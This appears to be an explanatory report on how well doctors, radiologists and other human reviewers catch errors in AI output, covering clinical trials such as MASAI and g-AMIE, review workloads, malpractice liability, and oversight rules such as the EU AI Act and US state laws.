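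Suppose a clinic plants one error in every 100 cases and each reviewer checks 40 cases a day. A reviewer would see 50 planted errors in 125 working days. If the reviewer caught 20 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Ten such reviewers would see 500 planted errors, which would reduce the margin for their combined catch rate to about four points. Without planted errors, specialists would first have to find the AI's own mistakes. If the AI were wrong once in 100 cases, that would mean re-examining about 5,000 cases to find 50 mistakes.

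The tests might also keep reviewers alert. Reviewers become complacent when errors are rare, and in this example the planted errors would double the number they encounter. A clinic would need to check that reviewers also caught more of the AI's own errors and did not reject more of its correct answers.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the catch rate will be misleading. One way to ensure this is to reuse mistakes the AI has made before. A law firm would need to plant real cases described inaccurately as well as invented cases.

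The clinic or firm also has to withdraw every planted error that reviewers miss before anyone acts on it, for example by filling a prescription or filing a brief. The London patient's false diabetes diagnosis stayed on his record even after a reviewer noticed it, so a reliable system would have to remove planted errors automatically.

It is unclear whether any hospital or law firm has tested its staff by planting errors in AI output. The closest evidence comes from experiments like Schlicker's, in which participants knew they were in a study. An employer who wants to replace doctors or lawyers with less trained reviewers could first test both groups on the same planted errors.

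## Where should expert review sit when AI does the first pass?

The strongest evidence that AI can safely save experts' time comes from breast screening. In a large Swedish trial, software decided which scans needed a second radiologist, but a radiologist still read every scan. Much less evidence supports having doctors approve an AI's plans remotely. The main studies of both arrangements kept experienced doctors as the reviewers.

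### Does the expert add anything?

Early research on LLMs suggested that the expert might add nothing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google, scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

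GPT-4 is now obsolete. The comparison was also not quite fair to the physicians. The researchers had refined their prompt and always included the whole vignette, while the physicians wrote their own prompts, and some had hardly used the software before.

A year later, several of the same researchers reused the same six vignettes. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians paste each vignette into a customised version of GPT-4, which compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised both. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% with their usual resources and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion.

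Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from physicians taking a second look at the case, because no group reconsidered its answers without AI. But the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well without answering twice, so a second look probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Among physicians who answered first, the AI's opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

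The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's summary and 87% according to its results section, based on only 30 answers. Neither group of physicians scored significantly differently from the AI, so the trial doesn't show that physicians improved or worsened its answers.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI was a good anchor because it scored about 90% and the researchers planted no errors. The result seems to contradict the advice to form one's own view first, but following that advice might work better with a less accurate AI.

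*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a 2025 trial with 92 physicians, tested decisions about treatment and care rather than diagnosis. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that GPT-4 raised the physicians' scores but slowed them down, and that physicians using it did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies. In those studies, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

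Beating both the clinician and the AI is a demanding test for a team. If all three were equally accurate, and each study measured them with some random error, the team would score highest about a third of the time by chance. "Fewer than half" could therefore mean that teams have no real advantage over their better member, or that they have one in some tasks. A team can also be useful without passing the test, for example if it is nearly as accurate as the AI and makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

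*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises an analysis of 74 studies from many fields by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. Experts may therefore have less to add as AI improves. The medical reference service epocrates summarises an argument that physicians' supervision may sometimes lower accuracy, partly because experts are especially reluctant to follow an algorithm.

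### What a vignette leaves out

Vignette scores are a poor guide to whether a clinic could do without the expert, because a clinician has already gathered and selected the findings in each vignette. Goh and colleagues removed terms that would have given away the diagnosis, replacing "livedo reticularis", for example, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. But somebody had already examined the patient's skin and thought the rash worth recording, and an AI in a clinic would need somebody to do that first.

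Vignettes may also suit LLMs, which are trained on text that includes many similar cases. Even so, the AI's output in Everett's trial described one patient as having a fever when the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The physician using the AI noticed and corrected the error.

Newer tests are closer to clinical practice. Gupta cites a 2026 study of MIRA, an autonomous AI system, on 311 cases with simulated electronic health records. MIRA was right in 87.8% of them, compared with 78.1% for physicians. But a health record, like a vignette, contains only what somebody has already asked, measured or written down. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hager and others that tested older LLMs on 2,400 real cases. It also assessed how well the models gathered information and interpreted laboratory results, and found that accurate diagnosis did not guarantee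 good performance on these other tasks.

A vignette also ends before anyone has to take responsibility for the patient. In practice, somebody has to order the test, read the result, admit that the first diagnosis was wrong and tell the patient. A score for one diagnosis doesn't measure any of this.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's diagnostic system AMIE at a primary care practice, where it took histories by text chat from real patients with urgent concerns. The human supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, although AMIE did not have access to patients' records. But the supervisors watched in real time, which uses up much of the staff time that an AI interviewer is supposed to save.

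### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two radiologists. In the AI group, software marked suspicious spots and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

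The table combines these results with the detection and workload figures in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
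| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

If every woman in the usual group had two readings, a 44.2% cut in readings means about 88% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reading. Radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, and did not raise significantly more false alarms.

The difference in interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer (82 compared with 93), but this could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did.

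AI-supported screening found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about two fewer cancers per 10,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared by then if screening had missed them. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm.

The single radiologist still mattered. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at women already diagnosed with cancer. The version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so about 13% would have gone to one reader. If the same was true in MASAI, single radiologists found about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened that the AI had not given its top score. The software gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers, so a lower score did not prove that a woman was healthy.

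ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening trial, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. The radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). The AI alone found 2% fewer, though the interval runs from 7% fewer to 4% more. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results. In a version with two radiologists and the AI, a high AI score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. With this design, neither a low score nor a false alarm can sway the radiologists during the first reading, although either could still influence the discussion.

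### An AI interview with a doctor's approval

A consultation is harder to divide up than a mammogram reading, because the interview determines what the reviewer sees. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that interviews patients but must not give them individual medical advice. It writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads these with the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

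Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario by text chat three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career doctor. The human interviewers worked under the same rules and wrote their own notes, without AI. The reviewing doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, did not know who had conducted each interview.

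| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Interview contained no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses, but independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans more highly. The reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. Their edits improved the early-career doctors' lists in about 12. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that reviewers and graders disagreed about what a good note should contain, which may explain some of the apparent harm. But the reviewers reliably corrected details that g-AMIE had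 invented or recalled incorrectly.

The study is weak evidence about replacing doctors with nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the early-career doctors, but they had more years of practice, and the doctors were not used to holding back their advice. None of the interviewers had trained for this format, and nurses could not examine patients over text chat. Vedadi and colleagues say they probably underestimated the clinicians' abilities.

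### How long does a sign-off take?

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation took doctors in an earlier study. At that pace, a doctor could cover about 1.7 times as many patients in the same hours.

Suppose a clinic wants a doctor who used to spend 15 minutes on each patient to cover 4.5 times as many by approving an AI's plans. The doctor would have about 3.3 minutes for each patient. At the pace of g-AMIE's reviewers, who took 60% of the original time, each review would take nine minutes. In an eight-hour day, the doctor's caseload would rise from 32 patients to 144. If the AI were right 95% of the time, about seven of those 144 plans would be wrong, and the doctor would have to find them while working more than twice as fast as those reviewers. On the same assumptions, Akido's street doctors, whose caseloads rose from about 200 to 350, would have about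 8.6 minutes for each patient.

A doctor who reads 250 words a minute can read about 830 words in 3.3 minutes, with no time left to think or edit. That may be enough time to read the AI's note, but not a long transcript as well. In one of Vedadi's scenarios, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have found its reasoning consistent.

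The lawyers who check uncontested debt cases for the Los Angeles court already work at about this speed, and some errors get past them.

Working with AI also may not always save time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies that measured the time taken. Working with AI took an average of 0.4 minutes longer, with an interval from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

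Approving a finished plan may also be the wrong way to use an expert. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports another finding from Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 studies. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed work on to the other. Remote sign-off is a hand-off of this kind, but the studies covered different tasks, so the order of work may not have caused the difference.

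### Passing uncertain cases to an expert

An average of 3.3 minutes per case would be less worrying if the doctor could spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. One minute on each of the easiest 80% would leave nearly 13 minutes for each of the rest. But it is difficult to know which cases are easy before anyone has looked at them closely.

Some systems let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and pass the others to a person. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It marks 200 cases as uncertain, and these include 70 of its 100 errors. Without seeing the AI's answer, a doctor is right 85% of the time and a less trained worker 65%. A doctor who reviews the AI's answers keeps 98% of the right ones and corrects 40% of the wrong ones.

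| Arrangement | Cases a person handles | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 100 |
| Doctor reviews every answer | 1,000 | 78 |
| Doctor decides the 200 uncertain cases | 200 | 60 |
| Doctor decides 200 cases chosen at random | 200 | 110 |
| Less trained worker decides the 200 uncertain cases | 200 | 100 |

Passing cases from the AI to a person reduces errors only if the person gets fewer of them wrong than the AI would. Of the 200 uncertain cases, the doctor gets 30 wrong and the AI gets 70 wrong. The less trained worker also gets 70 wrong, so passing the cases to that worker doesn't reduce errors.

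The doctor's 85% may be too high, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, as they were for the dermatologists who tested CORA. The AI's uncertainty also has to predict its errors well. In the example, 30 of its mistakes are among the 800 cases that nobody reviews, and an AI that was often confidently wrong would leave many more unreviewed.

Researchers have tried to build systems that identify which cases to pass on to an expert. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Wilder and others trained software to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The software was trained to do best where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to defer to them. Bokov and colleagues cite newer research in which software that analysed medical text made more reliable diagnoses when it could leave uncertain cases undecided.

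ASHABot is a chatbot for community health workers in India, who get only several weeks of training. According to Vedadi and colleagues, it forwards questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer that then improves the chatbot's knowledge base. The nurse-midwives see only the questions it forwards, so a confident wrong answer would still go straight to the health worker.

An expert can also set limits before the AI gives advice. In 2025, the US drug regulator cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Gupta writes that clinicians set the targets and limits, and that the system can withhold advice or tell patients to seek help. The limits can prevent a dangerously large dose even if nobody reviews that day's advice. This works because a clinician can express most of the danger as a number. Setting such limits would be much harder for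 a first consultation about chest pain.

### When is it safe to save expert time?

MASAI saved radiologists' time under favourable conditions. The task was narrow, a specialist still read every scan, and the researchers compared the results with ordinary screening. They also followed the women for two years, which revealed many of the cancers screening had missed. Such follow-up is uncommon. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which reviewed 140 studies, found that most assessed short-term task performance rather than patients' outcomes.

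These results do not carry over to a clinic that replaces the single radiologist with a less trained reader. By the earlier estimates, such a reader would encounter roughly one detectable cancer in every 1,000 low-score mammograms, under conditions that encourage complacency. If the reader missed half of the cancers a radiologist would have found, screening would lose about 0.4 cancers per 1,000 women, or nearly a third of the extra 1.4 that AI-supported screening found in MASAI. Good training could reduce the loss, but a trial would need about 100,000 women to measure the effect on interval cancers as precisely as MASAI did.

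The case for less trained staff is weaker still in general consultations, because the task is broad and the reviewer may not find out what the interview missed. Penda's trial in Kenya followed patients' outcomes, but it had no comparison group treated by doctors. In g-AMIE's simulation, even experienced doctors added little to the AI's diagnoses. That result could tempt an employer to use a cheaper reviewer, but scenarios played by actors can't show how often an experienced doctor would prevent a rare disaster.

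Legal services have no equivalent of the interval cancer, because a legal error may never come to light, while a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. A court or law firm that let AI decide which files an expert reads would have to look for the AI's errors by having experts regularly re-examine a random sample of the files it had cleared.

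## Who is answerable when a professional follows wrong AI advice?

A clinician who acts on wrong AI advice is usually answerable for it, often alongside an employer that pays the damages. Patients have found it much harder to hold the developer liable. Most rules on human review specify who must check the AI's output, but not how well. Courts have penalised lawyers for filing false citations generated by AI, but few judgments deal with clinicians' use of AI.

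### How negligence law judges the clinician

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused their injury. The standard is roughly what a competent clinician in the same specialty would have done. Under two older judgments, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, a doctor in England can defend a decision by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have supported it, unless the court finds that view illogical. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS in England. Its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that these tests still apply, but that no case law has yet clarified how they apply to AI.

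Under these tests, a professional is not automatically negligent for following wrong advice or rejecting right advice. Suppose an AI recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient risks liability, because the dose departs from standard care. A doctor who gives the standard dose instead is probably protected, even if the higher dose would have worked better. This gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, at least until following AI advice becomes standard practice.

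Doctors have less protection in diagnosis, because a radiologist cannot look up in a guideline whether a particular shadow is a tumour. If the radiologist dismisses a correct AI alert, the patient's lawyer can point to the alert. If the radiologist accepts a wrong all-clear, the lawyer can argue that a competent colleague would have seen the tumour. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) calls this a "double bind". The phrase slightly overstates the problem, since a mistake that a competent colleague could also have made is not negligent.

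*Acting with AI* (2026) compares AI advice with advice from a human consultant. A doctor who relies on a radiologist's reading must still question obvious errors and ask about anything unclear, which the paper calls a duty to "cross-examine". It argues that this duty should depend on what the software reveals, and that a doctor who ignores both the model's displayed uncertainty and a recommendation to verify the answer should bear part of the blame. This is sensible if the warning appears on doubtful answers. But a developer could put it on every answer, which would shift blame to doctors without helping them decide which answers to doubt.

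Inexperience is a poor defence in English courts, which judge staff by the post they fill. A trainee doing a specialist's job must meet the standard of that job, although asking a senior colleague for help may be enough to meet it. An employer who has a less trained worker use AI to make decisions that a doctor would normally make can't assume that courts will expect less of that worker.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, had participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

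| AI's advice and the doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

US adults rated doctors about 0.4 points higher for giving a dose the AI had recommended than for giving the same dose against the AI's advice, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. They judged doctors who followed AI advice to give a nonstandard dose about as reasonable as those who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. This suggests that jurors may be kinder to doctors who follow nonstandard AI advice than legal theory predicts.

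The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas US juries decide between competing experts. But the study used a single written case, and its physicians worked at academic hospitals and did not necessarily have experience as court experts.

### The employer and the developer

Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. NHS Resolution says its cover applies even when staff use AI in unapproved ways to treat NHS patients, although it does not cover the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS Resolution expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against AI developers. Pulse reports that NHS England has warned GP practices they may be liable for claims involving AI that transcribes consultations.

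In the US, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a patient suing the hospital over a doctor's mistake may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. Hospitals can also be liable for their own failures. Medical Economics (2025) warns that they risk liability if they don't vet and govern AI tools properly.

Suing the developer is harder. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about injuries involving software, some of them outside health care. Courts often hesitated to treat software as a product, a step that would have let patients use product liability law. Patients also had to identify a specific design flaw, not just show that the software gave a wrong answer.

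In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". The physicians followed the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the argument that they should have questioned the software or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence gave physicians the final decision.

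A human reviewer can therefore reduce a developer's liability without catching any errors. *Explainability matters* (2025) similarly argues that keeping a human in control narrows the scope for claims against manufacturers, while giving the AI more autonomy would widen it. Patients may sue the doctor even when the software is at fault, because a defect is hard to prove.

A new EU directive should make claims against developers easier. According to the Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), the directive treats software as a product, stops developers from excluding their liability by contract, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. It should also apply in Northern Ireland, but Great Britain still relies on a 1987 law written mainly for physical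 goods, which the Law Commission is reviewing. Even under the new directive, a developer could argue that an AI is not defective if it is wrong only as often as its documentation predicts.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. HSJ (2026) reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Only two of the 2025 complaints went to a full investigation. We can't infer from these numbers how often AI harms patients, partly because negligence claims take years to appear.

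### What mock jurors thought of a missed brain bleed

In a 2026 experiment published in Nature Health, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The patient had arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. Another doctor then gave the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage.

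Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. The others read that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again after seeing its alert. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had looked twice. The difference of about 22 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

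The AI was right both times in that experiment, so it did not test wrong advice. Bernstein's team had compared right and wrong AI advice in a study of more than 1,300 people, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When a radiologist missed a bleed without using AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Participants therefore blamed the radiologist no more for agreeing with a wrong AI than for missing the bleed without one, but much more for rejecting a correct AI. When they were told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, the share blaming a radiologist who agreed with it fell to a third.

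These attitudes could give radiologists a reason to accept alerts they don't believe. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 alerts, each with a 90% chance of being false, and so misses a bleed in about ten patients. If all ten sued and jurors behaved as they did in the experiment, the radiologist would lose seven or eight cases. Accepting all 100 alerts would avoid those lawsuits, but about 90 patients would have false findings on their reports. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the penalty for disagreeing with AI is too high, and that patients then suffer anxiety and needless follow-up. In the stroke case, a false alarm could also keep a patient from getting t-PA they needed.

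Reading twice would weaken this incentive, though Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that it would also take longer. Jurors may also be rewarding a routine that does little for patients, since people in the heart-sound experiment who answered first caught fewer of the AI's errors.

Real trials might turn out differently, because jurors would hear experts and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but hospitals and insurers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury would do.

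### Do the rules require competent review?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively". Developers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, detect problems and "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Another article requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

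The Act therefore requires more than a human signature. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training on LLMs. The Act also doesn't explicitly require a hospital to show that its overseers catch a given share of errors, though a regulator could interpret "effectively" as requiring such evidence.

These duties also don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley (2026), postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The stand-alone systems include AI that helps courts research and apply the law. Medical AI that counts as high-risk because it is a regulated device would fall under the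 later date.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software, not the professional who uses it. A federal statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images isn't exempt. The FDA's 2022 guidance generally denied the exemption to software that gave a single recommendation, partly because people are more likely to defer to one answer than to a list. In January 2026, the agency relaxed this position for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance is not binding, and the test for exemption doesn't cover whether anyone has the time or knowledge to review the software's reasoning.

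California comes closer to requiring competent review in health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary. AI may not make the denial, and the reviewer must consider the patient's history and circumstances, but the law sets no minimum review time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, working from a list of claims flagged by software. Cigna disputed the report. A reviewer working at that speed could hardly have considered a patient's history, but a regulator would need the time records to know how long the review took.

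Other state laws restrict what AI may do or claim to be. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada bars companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed clinician is providing the care. This protects patients from mistaking a chatbot for a doctor but does not affect how carefully a doctor reviews the chatbot's work.

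### Licensing and substitution

Licensing laws probably limit the replacement of skilled staff more than AI laws do. Each US state decides which professions may diagnose, prescribe or perform procedures. About half of states let nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Medical assistants can't do either, even with AI software. They can take a patient's history and enter the answers, so a company like Akido can use them for the interview as long as a licensed clinician makes the decisions. The law may therefore require a doctor to approve the decisions but not to meet the patient.

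Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reported in May that a person still had to approve each prescription renewal in Utah's pilot with Doctronic, though the pilot may eventually drop that requirement. The state medical board had asked in April for the pilot to be suspended, but the agencies running it refused. Axios also describes a proposal by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel to license clinical AI much as states license doctors. Licensing could require proof that an AI is competent before it works alone, but it would not show whether the people reviewing the AI's work are competent.

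None of the AI rules above sets a minimum review time, a staffing ratio or the share of AI errors that reviewers must catch. Some older rules limit how many people a doctor can supervise. Texas, for example, generally lets a doctor delegate prescribing to no more than seven full-time nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Such a cap doesn't limit how many AI-drafted plans the doctor may approve in a day.

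Governments can regulate checking in much more detail. In 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers, the US Congress ordered stricter rules for reading cervical smears. A slide reader may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must recheck at least 10% of the cases that technologists call negative, and slide readers must pass a yearly test. A similar rule for clinics could cap the number of AI plans a doctor approves each day and require a second doctor to recheck a random sample. The cap would be harder to set than the one for slides, because a prescription renewal and a first consultation need very different amounts of time.

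### Does human review only shift the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely control fails. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, similarly warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks". In one of its hypothetical cases, a radiologist misses a lung cancer after being reassured by an AI's all-clear. The Society thinks the developer should share liability, but fears that under current UK law the radiologist could bear all of it. The Society has an interest in this argument because its members face the claims.

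Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies give false reassurance and help justify the use of faulty systems. He wanted agencies to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

Human review does catch some errors, and the dermatologists who used CORA ended up with the right answer in about a third of the decisions where it was wrong. Review also gives an injured patient someone to sue, and it is usually easier to show that a doctor was careless than to find a flaw in a model. The threat of liability might also make doctors check more carefully, although physicians in China did no better after reading that they were fully responsible.

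This reply is a good reason to hold doctors liable for careless checking, but a poor reason to hold them solely liable when they had no realistic chance of catching the error. A doctor with three minutes per patient may not have chosen that workload. The employer usually decides which AI to buy, who reviews its output and how long they have, and it can measure how many errors they catch. It has more financial reason to measure this if it pays for its reviewers' mistakes than if it can leave the liability with a contractor.

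Record-keeping rules can also push reviewers towards agreement. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from the perspective of South African malpractice insurance, advises doctors to keep detailed notes whenever they disagree with AI. A busy doctor who has to write a paragraph to reject advice, but only click to accept it, will accept more of it. NHS Resolution's guidance partly avoids this by asking for reasons for following advice as well as for overriding it, although an LLM could easily write those reasons.
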